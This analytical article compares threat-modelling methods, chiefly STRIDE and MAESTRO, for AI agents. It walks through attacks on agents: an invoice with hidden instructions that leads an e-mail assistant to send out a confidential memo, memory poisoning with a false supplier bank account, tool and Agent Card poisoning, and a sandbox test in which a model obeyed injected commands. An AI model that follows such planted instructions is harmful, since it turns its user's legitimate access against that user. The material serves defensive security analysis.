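# Threat modelling frameworks for AI agents: MAESTRO and its alternatives compared with conventional attack modelling

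## How conventional threat modelling works, and what an AI agent changes

Threat modelling is a structured way of listing how attacks could harm a system and deciding what to do about them. Software teams usually do it at the design stage, while the system is still easy to change. Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg wrote down Microsoft's first method in 1999. Their six threat categories, known by the acronym STRIDE, remain the field's de facto baseline (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar et al., *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, 2026).

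AI agents are a new and difficult subject for threat modelling. In an agent, a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, often over many steps and with memory. Since 2025 several groups have published threat-modelling methods for agents, the best known being MAESTRO, from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. The case for a new method rests on the claim that general methods, which were made for ordinary software, overlook what is peculiar to agents. Judging that claim requires knowing what the general methods do and how well analysts perform with them on software without AI.

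Both general and specialised methods aim to answer four questions. What is the team building? What could go wrong with it? What will the team do about that? Has it done the job well enough? The Threat Modeling Manifesto, written by a group of practitioners, set out these questions in 2020, and an opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine applies them to AI. A diagram answers the first question, a list of threats the second, a list of countermeasures and accepted risks the third, and a review or testing the fourth. STRIDE mainly helps with the second question by giving the team a starting point.

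### Diagrams, boundaries and STRIDE

A data-flow diagram is a drawing of a system's processes, data stores, outside parties and the flows between them. *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* describes the version the company used when Adam Shostack ran its process. A rectangle stands for anything outside the team's control, such as a person or another website. A circle stands for running code, a pair of parallel lines for data at rest in a file or database, and an arrow for moving data. A dotted line marks a trust boundary, where data or requests pass from a less trusted party to a more trusted one. Microsoft's diagrams typically held between 10 and 150 elements. Shostack says the company used these diagrams because engineers grasp them quickly and because a great many attacks on software travel with the data.

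The analyst then checks each element in turn for six kinds of threat. Spoofing means posing as another user or program. Tampering means altering data or code without permission. Repudiation means that someone can deny having done something. Information disclosure means that someone learns what they should not. Denial of service means that legitimate users lose access, and elevation of privilege means that someone gains powers reserved for others.

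Not every category applies to every element. Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen set out the standard mapping in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*: spoofing and repudiation apply to outside parties, tampering, disclosure and denial of service apply to stores and flows, and all six categories apply to processes. For each pairing, the analyst works down a "threat tree", a branching checklist of concrete threats, and keeps those that the design's stated assumptions allow. For instance, the analyst rules out an attack that intercepts a secure channel if the system doesn't have one. The analyst then describes each remaining threat in writing and notes how to prevent or detect it.

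Shostack traces the mapping to an unpublished analysis by two Microsoft colleagues, who studied catalogued vulnerabilities and cases at the company's security response centre. The mapping covers the kinds of problem for which Microsoft issues updates, and he expected other organisations to extend or replace it.

The complaints about STRIDE are old too. *TRACE* (2026), which surveys the common methods before proposing another, lists several: large diagrams produce too many threats, the result depends on the quality of the diagram, the threats aren't ranked, and the categories don't specify who the actor is or whether anyone authorised the action. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) adds, from work on a power-grid test system, that analysing one component at a time could miss threats that arise only between components. In a variant called STRIDE per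 interaction, the analyst examines the exchanges between elements instead. LINDDUN is a related method for privacy threats, with seven categories of its own.

### Methods that start from the attacker

An attack tree begins with something an attacker wants. The analyst writes the goal at the top and the ways of reaching it underneath, and splits each way into smaller steps until the steps are concrete enough to price. Bruce Schneier made the technique popular in the late 1990s. Suppose the goal is a confidential memo about an acquisition, and suppose these prices, which are invented:

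- Obtain the memo (any one branch is enough)
  - Bribe an employee who can open it: $20,000
  - Log in as an administrator (both steps are necessary)
    - Steal the password: $3,000
    - Defeat the second login check: $5,000

When every step is necessary, the costs are added together, so the administrator route costs $8,000. When any branch will do, a sensible attacker takes the cheapest, so getting the memo costs $8,000 rather than $20,000. A defender can then work out how each countermeasure changes that figure. Doubling the price of a bribe would leave it at $8,000, while a better login check that costs $15,000 to defeat would raise it to $18,000. In practice, most of the costs are guesses, and a tree includes only the branches that somebody thought of.

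PASTA, the Process for Attack Simulation and Threat Analysis, puts attack modelling inside a longer procedure. Tony UcedaVélez and Marco Morana set it out in a book in 2015. A team goes through seven stages:

1. Define the business objectives.
2. Define the technical scope.
3. Break the application down into components and flows.
4. Analyse threats, using what is known about real attackers.
5. Look for weaknesses and vulnerabilities.
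6. Model the attacks that would exploit them, often as trees.
7. Work out risk and impact, and choose countermeasures.

Because the team starts with what the business stands to lose, the method includes a way to rank threats, which STRIDE lacks. It also takes much more work and needs people who do not usually come to security meetings.

MITRE ATT&CK is a catalogue of what intruders have done in real networks, compiled by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. It does not include a procedure for threat modelling. The catalogue is organised by tactic and technique. A tactic is the purpose of a step, such as initial access, persistence or exfiltration (getting data out). A technique is a way of achieving that purpose, as phishing is a way of getting initial access. A defender can write out an intrusion as a sequence of techniques and check whether the company would block or at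 least notice each one.

### The parts of an agent, and three ways in

An agent has a model, instructions written by the developer and the user, and tools, such as functions that run code, search, send messages or make payments. The model produces text, including requests to use a tool. An agent usually also has memory, which it stores in one session and reads in the next, and some agents exchange messages with other agents. At each step, an ordinary program combines the instructions, the user's request, any documents, the relevant memories and the latest tool results into a single text, gives it to the model, and carries out any tool call the model returns.

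A conventional program separates instructions from data with type systems, access checks and fixed control flow, as *AgentSecBench* (2026) points out, whereas in an agent the distinction is often just prose in the prompt about which parts to trust. The model receives instructions and data together as a single text. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, calls the resulting confusion "instruction boundary collapse" and treats it as the root of several classes of attack.

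Prompt injection is the simplest of these threats. An attacker places text where a language model will read it, so that the model follows the attacker's instructions. The injection is direct when the attacker types it into the chat, and indirect when it arrives in a document, message or tool result. *PHANTOM-B* (Shostack, 2026), a white paper on threats to systems that call language models, gives an example with no technical content. An employee adds a story to an expense claim about a grandmother who found it better to approve out-of-policy expenses than to argue about them. If a model approves the claims and no other control exists, the employee's out-of-policy expense is approved.

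Memory poisoning is planting false or hostile content in what an agent stores and later relies on. For example, a message might lead an assistant to note down "this supplier's new bank account is the following". The harm comes weeks later, when the user asks for a payment and the message is no longer on the screen. Tool poisoning is hiding hostile instructions in a tool's description or output. Descriptions work well for this because the model reads them whenever it chooses a tool, and the user may never look at them.

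### An e-mail assistant, worked through

A company might give its finance manager an AI assistant that reads her mailbox, searches company files and can send messages from her address.

The diagram has two outside parties, the manager and the correspondents who write to her. The three processes are the mail service, the file-search service and the assistant, which contains the model. The three stores are the mailbox, the company files and the assistant's memory. Twelve flows connect these elements. Three carry incoming mail from a correspondent to the mail service, then to the mailbox, then to the assistant. Two carry the manager's requests and the assistant's answers. Three carry the assistant's query to the search service, the files the service fetches and the results it returns. Two carry writes to memory and reads from it. The last two carry outgoing mail from the assistant to the mail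 service, then to a correspondent. One trust boundary runs between the internet and the mail service, and another surrounds the company files, which are accessible only to requests with the manager's credentials.

The standard mapping gives 4 pairings of element and category for the outside parties, 18 for the processes, 9 for the stores and 36 for the flows. That makes 67 pairings to consider, even for a small system.

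Now a supplier sends a genuine invoice. Beneath the figures, it contains an instruction for any assistant that handles the message to find the acquisition memo and send it to an outside address. The manager asks for a summary of her new mail. The assistant reads the invoice, runs the search and sends the memo.

| Category | An ordinary threat in this diagram | How the hostile invoice fits |
|---|---|---|
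| Spoofing | A stranger forges the supplier's address | Poorly. The supplier is the supplier, though the paragraph does pass for a request from the manager |
| Tampering | Someone alters a message on its way, or edits a stored file | Poorly. The message arrives exactly as its sender wrote it |
| Repudiation | The manager denies having asked for a message to go out, and no log can settle it | Partly. The log correctly shows her assistant sending the memo, and leaves open whose idea it was |
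| Information disclosure | An outsider breaks into the file store or listens in on the mail | Well as a description of the harm, but nobody breaks in or listens in |
| Denial of service | A flood of mail uses up the assistant's quota | Not at all |
| Elevation of privilege | A bug in the search service returns files that the manager may not open | Partly. The supplier gets the use of her access, and the assistant never exceeds it |

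Every component and channel has behaved as designed. The mail service delivered authentic mail, the search service returned a file to someone entitled to it, and the memo was sent by the proper route from a proper account. Two of the six categories describe the outcome fairly well, but an analyst using those categories looks for a control that fails, and here all the controls hold. Security engineers have long called this pattern the confused deputy, in which someone gets a program to use its legitimate powers on their behalf.

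A careful analyst could still find the attack from this diagram alone. Because anyone can write to the mailbox, she could draw another trust boundary between it and the model, which would help her ask the right question about the flow across it. The standard diagram gives her little reason to add this boundary, because the mail has already crossed one to reach the company's side. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* similarly recommends treating the assembly of the prompt as a security boundary.

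The attack tree can accommodate the new attack without any change to its rules, once somebody has thought of it. The tree gains a third branch with three necessary steps: get a message into the mailbox ($10), find a wording that the model obeys ($500 in trial and error) and have the outgoing message escape notice ($200). The branch costs $710, which makes it the cheapest way to get the memo. If the company has the assistant ask the manager before it writes to a new address, the attacker must fool her as well. If that step costs $9,000, the branch rises to $9,710, and the administrator's password is again the cheapest way in, at $8,000.

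ATT&CK does about as well after the fact. The episode maps to phishing, then collection of data from a company repository, then exfiltration, even though no person clicked on anything and no malicious program ran. *MCPThreatHive* (2026), a paper on threats to agents' tools, argues, however, that STRIDE and ATT&CK both describe concrete system actions, such as file access and network connections, and do not natively capture an attack on a model's reasoning. In the invoice case, the file access and the network connection are both visible, but they look like normal activity.

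### What analysts miss when there is no AI

Studies of STRIDE on ordinary software show that analysts miss many threats, so it is risky to conclude that STRIDE fails on agents because agents are new.

Scandariato and colleagues taught the method to 57 master's students over three years of a university course and had them analyse an online publishing system for newspapers. In the first two years, ten teams of about four students each spent an average of 25.1 person-hours on the task. They found 1.8 correct threats per hour of modelling and searching, or 0.9 per hour including the time spent writing them up. The average team reported 21.1 correct threats and 4.9 wrong ones, and missed 38.7. On average, a team found 36% of the applicable threats. In the third year, four more teams analysed a version with login and access controls, using diagrams more than three times as large, and found an average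 of 31%.

Results varied widely between teams. One team found 53 threats and overlooked 2, while another found 8 and overlooked 52. Teams that spent longer did not find more. The students rated the steps as easy or of normal difficulty, and seem to have had little idea how much they had missed.

How the researchers counted overlooked threats matters for agents. Two experts went through Microsoft's threat trees, removed the entries that could not apply, and counted each remaining entry as overlooked if a team had given no example of it. The students were therefore missing threats on a checklist they had in front of them. A real threat absent from the trees could not count as overlooked, and if a team had reported one, it would have been marked wrong because a correct threat had to match an entry.

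So an analyst who overlooks prompt injection may have skipped an item on the list, which is common, or may have used a list that lacks it. These failures need different remedies, and a report that STRIDE missed half the threats in an agent, without further detail, does not distinguish them. The study by Scandariato and colleagues also could not show whether another method would have done better, because it was descriptive and every participant used STRIDE.

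Most controlled comparisons are between variants of STRIDE. In *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2022), 45 students analysed a home-monitoring system, some element by element and others interaction by interaction. The study found no significant difference in precision or in correct threats per hour, but could not show that the variants were equivalent either. The original experiment had found a difference in recall (the share of existing threats that analysts discover), but the replication did not test recall. Fewer studies involve professionals. *Finding security threats that matter*, by Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, compared ordinary STRIDE with a variant that considers risk from the start, using two industrial case studies. Both produced the same number of threats in a given time, but the participants who began with risk found twice as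 many high-priority threats.

Even the data-flow diagram, which nearly every method relies on, has a mixed record. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues cite later work by Mbaka in which a written description of the case or of the threats was sometimes more useful than the diagram for judging whether an analysis was complete.

### Do the old assumptions fail?

Microsoft argues that generative AI doesn't fit the assumptions of conventional threat modelling, which was developed for deterministic software with known code paths and predictable outputs. A generative model can give different outputs for the same input. It also tends to follow instructions, and the text it processes mixes instructions with data. Tools and memory then let one failure spread to other components. An Infosecurity Magazine article makes the same criticism of STRIDE, whose designers assumed deterministic software in which an attack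 shows up as the loss of a definite security property.

Prompt injection takes its name from SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Both attacks exploit the mixing of data with instructions, and STRIDE analysts have classified SQL injection for decades. Programmers can reliably stop SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep the typed text out of the command. The difference is that nobody has an equivalent defence for language models, and Shostack calls prompt injection "currently unsolvable".

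*STRIDE-AI* (2026) tested a partial defence against indirect prompt injection. In a sandbox, a test model obeyed commands in a malicious e-mail, granting administrator rights and dumping the user database. When the testers wrapped the e-mail in tags marking it as data, the model treated the same commands as passive text. Across the indirect injections in the test, the success rate fell from 75% to 10%. This was one case study on Llama-3-8b, a small model from 2024, so the figures are weak evidence about current systems. Still, if each new e-mail independently had a 10% chance of succeeding, an attacker who sent twenty would have a chance of 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, of getting at least one through.

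Randomness causes problems mainly at the third and fourth questions, where a team chooses countermeasures and decides whether they are good enough. One passed test is weak evidence that a control works, and a control that works nine times in ten needs another behind it. It is much less clear that randomness undermines the second question, where the team lists threats, because that list never needed to predict exactly what a system would do. Conventional diagrams have always included people, whose behaviour is also hard to predict. Shostack, describing Microsoft's practice, warned that engineers who fail to model people leave room for phishing, and said that how to model them was still an open problem. The finance manager's assistant can be tricked in much the same way as a gullible clerk, but it appears in the diagram as a circle, for code, rather than a rectangle, for people, and analysts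 expect code to follow its specification.

Microsoft also overstates the contrast when it writes that traditional threat modelling assumes risks can be "100% mitigated". Shostack describes Microsoft's own earlier process as having four ways to deal with a risk, one of which was to accept it.

Defenders of STRIDE reply that its categories name the effects of attacks. *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (2026), a paper on cars, similarly describes STRIDE as sorting threats by the attacker's objective and the security property at stake, not by the method of attack. A stolen memo is information disclosure whether the thief broke into an office or hid instructions for an AI agent in an invoice. On this view, new techniques cannot make the categories obsolete. Researchers still use them. *MCP-38* (2026), for example, assigns a STRIDE category to each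 of 38 threats to agents' tool connections.

That reply is sound for classifying known threats, though even then the choice of heading can be arbitrary. Sophos' *Unravelling the attack surface of AI systems* lists prompt injection under both spoofing and tampering, which fit the hostile invoice less well than the other headings that apply to it. But the second question calls for elicitation, or finding unknown threats, and a scheme that leaves out the method of attack doesn't help an analyst find a method they have never met. Shostack takes a position in between. He holds that the four questions and the data-flow diagram need no extension for language models, and that STRIDE still applies to the whole system but may not always address threats specific to the model. For those threats he proposes eight more headings, beginning with prompt injection, and asks analysts to use them to generate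 ideas without worrying about which heading a threat belongs under.

*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) shows the same division of labour in its analysis of a healthcare assistant built on a language model. The researchers covered the whole system by applying STRIDE to every element of the diagram. They then compiled a list of attacks, combining conventional infrastructure threats with AI-specific attacks from two catalogues, MITRE's ATLAS and the Top 10 of the security community OWASP. The list fell into three families: conventional attacks on the platform, attacks on the deployed model, and conversational attacks such as prompt injection.

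## MAESTRO: the layers, the steps and the 2026 revision

MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk and Outcome) sorts threats by where in the system they occur, whereas STRIDE sorts them by their effect. The analyst divides an agent system into seven layers, from the language model at the bottom to the surrounding users and other agents at the top, and goes through a list of threats for each.

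*Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (Huang, 2025) introduced MAESTRO on the Cloud Security Alliance's blog on 6 February 2025. Ken Huang runs DistributedApps.ai and co-chairs the Alliance's working groups on AI safety. In April 2025, OWASP published a guide to threat modelling for multi-agent systems. Agentic Threat Modeling, an open documentation project, later combined that guide with MAESTRO in a public playbook, which covers much that Huang's post left out.

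### The gaps Huang saw in older methods

Huang reviews six older methods: STRIDE, PASTA, LINDDUN, OCTAVE, Trike and VAST. OCTAVE assesses risk across a whole organisation, Trike begins with who may do what to which asset, and VAST automates threat modelling for teams that release software often. He reaches broadly the same conclusion about each method, that it is useful but covers few or no attacks specific to AI and needs extending.

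The missing material falls into four groups. The first is autonomy, because an agent may act unpredictably or pursue the wrong goal. Huang's example is a corrupted trading agent that maximises losses. The second is attacks on machine learning, such as poisoning the training data, fooling an image classifier with stickers on a stop sign, or copying a commercial model by sending it many queries. The third is interaction between agents, which might collude to fix prices or exploit one another's weaknesses. The fourth concerns the whole system, where Huang lists decisions nobody can explain and a supply chain of ready-made models, software libraries and training data of unknown origin.

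Most of Huang's criticisms are about missing content. STRIDE has no entry for poisoned training data, but a team can add a list of such attacks and keep the rest of the method, as the researchers who analysed the healthcare assistant did. Supply-chain attacks aren't unique to AI, although models and training data give a team more to check. Huang's criticisms about autonomy and interaction are stronger, because a data-flow diagram shows what information an agent receives and sends but has no way to show the agent's goals.

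### Seven layers and fifty threats

Huang's layers, with some of the threats he lists for each, are these:

1. Foundation models: the language model, or another kind of model, at the core of the agent. Threats include adversarial examples (inputs crafted to make the model err), backdoors (hidden triggers that set off behaviour the attacker has chosen) and membership inference, in which an outsider works out whether a particular record was in the training data.
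2. Data operations: the databases, document stores and retrieval systems that supply the model with information. An attacker might steal stored data, alter it, or feed malicious content into the retrieval system.
3. Agent frameworks: the software with which developers build the agent. A library might contain malicious code, or weak checks on user input might let an attacker run code.
4. Deployment and infrastructure: the servers, networks and cloud services on which everything runs. An attacker might tamper with a packaged program before installation, use the company's computers to mine cryptocurrency, or move from one compromised machine to others.
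5. Evaluation and observability: the tests, logs and dashboards with which people monitor the agent. Confidential data might leak through the logs, or an attacker might feed in false monitoring data to hide an intrusion.
6. Security and compliance: the controls that cut across every other layer. Huang assumes that the company also uses AI agents as security tools, and all seven of his threats here concern those agents. An attacker might evade one or take it over, for example.
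7. Agent ecosystem: the users, business applications and other agents with which the agent deals. A hostile agent might pose as a legitimate one, someone might manipulate an agent into misusing its tools, or a seller might post fake reviews in a marketplace for agents.

The seven lists contain 50 entries, 13 of them in the top layer. Some entries repeat the same threat against a different target. For example, four are denial-of-service attacks, one each against the data stores, the framework, the servers and the evaluation systems.

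The omissions matter more. None of the seven lists contains prompt injection. Huang mentions it later, among eight agent design patterns, as a threat to chatbots that accept almost any input, and his example is a user who gets a chatbot to produce harmful text. Indirect injection, as in the hostile invoice, is a different attack. The post has no entry for it or for memory poisoning. Both would fit under broader entries such as "agent tool misuse", but only an analyst who already knew about them would put them there.

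### From six steps to ten phases

Huang's procedure has six steps:

1. Break the system down into the seven layers, and define what each agent can do, what it is for and what it interacts with.
2. Go through the list for each layer and adapt the threats to the system.
3. Look for cross-layer threats, which start in one layer and do their harm in another.
4. Rate the likelihood and impact of each threat.
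5. Plan countermeasures for single layers, for the connections between layers and for attacks specific to AI.
6. Put the countermeasures in place, watch for new threats and update the model as the system changes.

The third step has no counterpart in checking a diagram element by element. In Huang's example, an attacker breaks into the servers (layer 4), reaches a running agent, and plants false data in its store (layer 2). The next update of the model learns from that data, so the attack ends in layer 1. An analyst who looked at each layer separately would see a server break-in, a data problem and a model problem, and might assign them to three different teams. Huang doesn't explain how to search the 21 pairs of layers for such chains, but he offers five broad types of cross-layer threat, such as lateral movement and data leakage, as a guide. The fourth step is also incomplete, because it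 refers to a risk matrix that the post does not contain.

The later playbook fills both gaps. Agentic Threat Modeling's *MAESTRO Threat Modeling Process* has ten phases:

1. Establish what the system does for the business, how critical it is and which regulations apply.
2. Assign every component to a layer and map the data flows.
3. Identify who might attack, with what resources and for what reason.
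4. Mark the trust boundaries and check the controls at each crossing.
5. Follow valuable data and credentials from creation to deletion.
6. Identify threats, layer by layer and then across layers.
7. Plan countermeasures.
8. Check the source code to see which countermeasures exist.
9. Assess the remaining risk, and name a person responsible for each risk the company accepts or defers.
10. Publish the results and set the events that will trigger a revision.

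Much of what the playbook adds is conventional. Phases 1 and 7 have close equivalents in PASTA, STRIDE diagrams normally show trust boundaries and data flows, and attack trees start from attackers' motives. The playbook uses the layers themselves in phases 2 and 6, but they were evidently not enough on their own.

Phase 6 also includes new material on agents. Prompt injection is now first on the layer 1 checklist, and the layer 2 checklist includes poisoning of shared memory. Seven ready-made patterns help the analyst find cross-layer threats. One of them is the confused deputy, the pattern behind the hostile invoice. At every layer, the analyst also considers four properties of agents: non-determinism, autonomy, the agent's own identity and credentials, and communication with other agents. Agentic Threat Modeling's *Agentic Risk Factors* describes these as amplifiers of threats, not threats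 in themselves. At layer 5, for instance, non-determinism makes it hard to define normal behaviour, and so to decide when an alarm should go off.

Agentic Threat Modeling's *Risk Scoring Methodology* supplies the missing matrix. The analyst gives each threat one of four severity grades and one of four likelihood grades, then looks up the resulting risk level. The hostile invoice from the previous section exposes confidential data, so its severity is high. The attack path is straightforward, so its likelihood is "likely". Together these make the risk critical, the top level, and the company should not deploy the assistant until it has a countermeasure.

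A formula then takes account of existing countermeasures:

Effective risk = risk level × (1 − implementation status)

A critical rating counts as 4 and a partly implemented countermeasure as 0.5, so the effective risk is 4 × (1 − 0.5) = 2, equivalent to medium. A fully implemented countermeasure counts as 1 and reduces the effective risk to zero. This suits a software patch better than a defence against prompt injection, which may be fully installed and still fail one time in ten. The playbook allows for this by counting a control with partial coverage as 0.5 and by assessing residual risk separately. Even so, a control that stops half of all attempts and one that stops nine in ten would both score 0.5.

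Agentic Threat Modeling's *Quick Reference* estimates that the full process takes two to five days and a minimal version two to four hours. The e-mail assistant would need the full process because it handles confidential files. For comparison, the student teams in Scandariato and colleagues' study spent about 25 person-hours on STRIDE. A team can also open the playbook in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which then asks the members about their system. According to Agentic Threat Modeling, the AI then identifies the threats and plans the countermeasures, and people review the results. Whatever the team types in goes to Anthropic for processing, which is awkward for a document describing a company's weaknesses.

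### The e-mail assistant, layer by layer

To apply MAESTRO to the finance manager's assistant, an analyst first assigns its parts to layers. The model goes in layer 1. The mailbox, files, search service and memory go in layer 2. The program that assembles the prompt and carries out the model's requests goes in layer 3. The servers go in layer 4, the logs in layer 5, and the manager's credentials and the file-access rules in layer 6. The manager and her correspondents go in layer 7, along with the mail service if an outside company runs it.

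This step already shows the analyst more than the STRIDE diagram did. The diagram had a single circle for the assistant, while the layers separate the model from the program that acts on its output. The company can install a check in that program, such as asking the manager before the assistant writes to a new address. The diagram also had no logs or servers. A more detailed diagram could have included all of these, but the drawing rules would not have prompted the analyst to add them.

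The table applies some of MAESTRO's threats to the assistant. Prompt injection and memory poisoning come from the playbook, as does the confused-deputy pattern that the cross-layer row follows. The other threats come from Huang's lists.

| Layer | Threat to the e-mail assistant | Beside the STRIDE table |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | Prompt injection: a hidden paragraph in an invoice redirects the model | New. STRIDE covered the resulting disclosure but not this way of causing it |
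| 2. Data operations | Data exfiltration: an intruder copies the company files | Information disclosure under another name |
| 2. Data operations | Memory poisoning: a message leads the assistant to store a false bank account | Mostly new. The effect is tampering, but the assistant writes the false note itself |
| 3. Agent frameworks | Compromised component: a library in the assistant's program contains malicious code | Tampering under another name |
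| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | Denial of service: a flood of mail uses up the assistant's quota | The same threat under the same name |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | Data leakage: the logs contain text from confidential files, and support staff can read them | Information disclosure, from a store that the diagram left out |
| 6. Security and compliance | Bias: an AI mail filter checks English messages well and Polish ones badly | Not an attack, though an attacker could exploit it by writing in Polish |
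| 6. Security and compliance | Lack of explainability: nobody can tell why the filter let the invoice through | Not an attack. It makes an investigation harder |
| 7. Agent ecosystem | Agent impersonation: a hostile program poses as a supplier's agent | Spoofing under another name |
| 7. Agent ecosystem | Agent tool misuse: the supplier gets the assistant to search and send on his behalf | New. Elevation of privilege fitted only in part |
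| Cross-layer | The invoice passes from the supplier to the mailbox, the model and the tools, and the memo goes out by mail | New as a chain |

Three of the new rows describe the same attack. The prompt injection row covers how the hostile invoice works, the tool misuse row covers what it makes the assistant do, and the cross-layer row combines them. So MAESTRO adds two attacks to the STRIDE table, the invoice and the poisoned memory, and points to a leak through the logs. The two rows on layer 6 depend on the assumption that the company has an AI mail filter. Without one, nothing on Huang's list for that layer would apply to the assistant.

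The entry on tool misuse is probably the most useful in the original lists. It leads the analyst to ask how somebody might manipulate the assistant into using its tools wrongly, and the mailbox is an obvious place to look. STRIDE has no such question. The *Quick Reference* does place prompt injection under STRIDE's tampering category and the confused deputy under elevation of privilege, but somebody had to write those examples into the table first.

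The cross-layer row deals with the main difficulty in the STRIDE analysis, which was that every control held. Once the analyst has written out the chain, she can ask at each link whether the next component should trust what it receives, without having to find a broken control. Agentic Threat Modeling's *Worked Example*, a threat model for a customer-support agent, describes a similar attack. A customer injects a prompt that makes the agent look up another customer's record and include it in its reply. According to the entry, the attack is hard to detect "because each individual action appears legitimate".

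The same example shows why the length of a threat list is a poor measure of a method. The list has 18 threats, but three are largely the same theft of customer records, entered under layer 3, under layer 7 and as a cross-layer threat. At least four others need no attacker: the model invents an answer, tired reviewers approve bad replies, the logs are too thin to investigate a complaint, and a deleted customer's data stays in the search index. A company should deal with all four, but STRIDE was never meant to find them, so they shouldn't count as attacks it missed.

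### A layer is not an attacker

An analyst who knows that a threat belongs to layer 2 knows where to look, but not who would attack or why. Suppose a rival bidder wants the acquisition memo and a fraudster wants a payment. Both can send an invoice with hidden text, and both attacks pass through the mailbox and the model. But the rival needs the assistant to send out the memo, while the fraudster needs it to remember a false bank account until the manager next pays the supplier.

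Requiring the manager to approve messages to new addresses would stop the first attack but not the second. To stop the fraudster, the company might require someone to phone the supplier whenever bank details change. An analyst working only by layer could approve the first rule and assume the mailbox needs no further controls. An attack tree would separate the two attacks because each would have its own goal at the top.

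Phase 3 of the playbook is meant to supply the missing attackers. Analysts choose from outside attackers, malicious insiders, compromised agents, nation states and automated threats, then record what each wants and which layers it would target. Malicious customers top the list in the worked example for the customer-support agent, because whatever they type becomes part of the model's input. Compromised agents fit awkwardly among the attackers. They can do damage, but the goal belongs to whoever took them over, whom the analyst still has to identify.

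### Bishop Fox's flight-booking agent

*Taking Maestro in Stride*, a guide from the security consultancy Bishop Fox, advises on when to use STRIDE and when to use MAESTRO. It argues that STRIDE assumes each part of a system has a fixed role, whereas an agent can be a process, a data store, a data flow and an actor at once. The guide follows three versions of an agent that books the cheapest flights for employees.

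In the first version, the agent only looks up approved vendors and travel profiles in an internal database. Bishop Fox considers STRIDE sufficient here, because replacing the agent with an ordinary program would hardly change the threats. That is true only as long as nobody untrusted can write to the database. If vendors can edit their own entries, one could add an instruction for the agent, which would then no longer behave like an ordinary program. The playbook sets a lower threshold for using MAESTRO. Agentic Threat Modeling's *Overview* describes it as probably excessive for a single call to a model with no tools, memory or autonomy, but worth using for anything beyond that.

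The second version can also reach airlines' booking systems, company policies and the approval process. For this version, Bishop Fox uses MAESTRO and goes through its layers. Malicious text in a policy file might lead the agent to treat the wrong vendor as the preferred one (layer 2). An intruder on the server might steal the keys to the booking systems and buy tickets directly (layer 4). An airline's reply might contain an instruction to skip the approval steps (layer 7). Other findings are simple mistakes, such as booking the right day in the wrong year because flights further ahead were cheaper.

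Bishop Fox's third version combines the methods by adding actors and trust boundaries, which it says changes the threat model significantly. One of the new threats is a vendor that moves part of its ticket price into additional fees, so that the agent picks an expensive flight while appearing to choose the cheapest. The vendor doesn't need to break into anything or hide instructions for the agent. The natural way to find this attack is to think about what a vendor wants. None of Huang's 50 entries describes it, and the closest is about manipulating the price of using an agent.

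Bishop Fox recommends using STRIDE for a broad view of the environment and MAESTRO for a detailed look at the agent, and treating the agent as a possible insider threat. This is sensible, although the guide's own examples show that it can be unclear which layer a problem belongs to. When the agent has more access than it needs, the second version puts the problem in layer 6 and the third puts it in layer 4. The remedy is the same either way, but the difference would matter to a company that gave each layer to a different team or compared threat models by counting the entries in each layer.

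### An early application to Google's A2A protocol

The inconsistency also appears in work by MAESTRO's inventor on A2A, the Agent-to-Agent protocol, which lets one agent hand a task to another. The first agent fetches the second one's Agent Card, a public file that gives its skills, its address and how to log in, then sends the task and receives the result. *Threat Modeling Google's A2A Protocol with the MAESTRO Framework* (Huang and Habler, 30 April 2025) lists 14 threats in the seven layers, most with a rating for likelihood and impact, and gives two examples of cross-layer attacks.

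Three of the 14 entries begin with an attacker putting malicious content into a message between agents, so 14 overstates the number of separate problems. The analysis lists this attack under layer 1 because the content misleads the model, under layer 2 because it corrupts the data, and under layer 3 because it arrives through the protocol. All three entries include checks on the incoming content, but layer 1 adds checking the model's output, layer 2 adds recording where data came from, and layer 3 adds signing messages.

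*Building A Secure Agentic AI Application Leveraging Google's A2A Protocol* (Habler, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reduced the list to ten threats and assigned most of them to more than one layer. It places a fake A2A server in layer 4, whereas the earlier analysis placed a server impersonating a trusted company in layer 3.

Nine of the ten threats could affect ordinary programs that exchange tasks over the internet. They include forged cards, repeated requests, stolen login tokens, altered results and disabled logs, and STRIDE has long covered all of these. The tenth, the poisoned Agent Card, depends on a language model. An attacker writes instructions into the description of an agent's skills, and another agent follows them when it reads the card. As with the invoice, nobody has forged or altered anything, because the card belongs to the attacker. A method designed for agents should be most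 valuable for threats of this kind.

The proposed defences are less convincing. Habler and colleagues suggest cleaning the card's text, allowing only certain characters, escaping special characters, enforcing a browser-style content policy and checking the card's structure. Programmers use most of these against code injection, where an attack needs unusual characters or a malformed field. A plain English sentence asking the agent to forward its files would pass nearly all of them. MAESTRO helped to identify this threat, but didn't lead to a countermeasure that fits it.

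### How much evidence there is

Huang's launch post contains no test of its claims. It gives short illustrative scenarios but doesn't work through a complete system or compare the threats analysts find using MAESTRO with those they find using STRIDE. Huang and Habler show that the method can organise an analysis of a real protocol, but they report no attack on a running system and no parallel analysis with STRIDE. Habler and colleagues' two case studies, on shared documents and on data analysis across departments, are hypothetical. The playbook's *Overview* also asserts, without evidence, that the layers will reveal threats that traditional methods miss.

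The closest thing to a comparison is a developer's account in the Cloud Security Alliance's *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*. A tool called TITO scanned code and classified threats with STRIDE-LM, a version of STRIDE that adds lateral movement. It would flag a database query as open to SQL injection, but would not trace the query's contents back to a model's tool call, and before that to user input that had crossed three trust boundaries unchecked. The developer says adding MAESTRO's classification changed what the tool could detect.

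That experience is useful, but it is weak evidence against STRIDE because the developer was judging their own tool. The failure was also in tracing data across trust boundaries, which conventional data-flow diagrams are designed to show. An analyst who drew the flow from the user to the model to the database could have found the problem without any layers.

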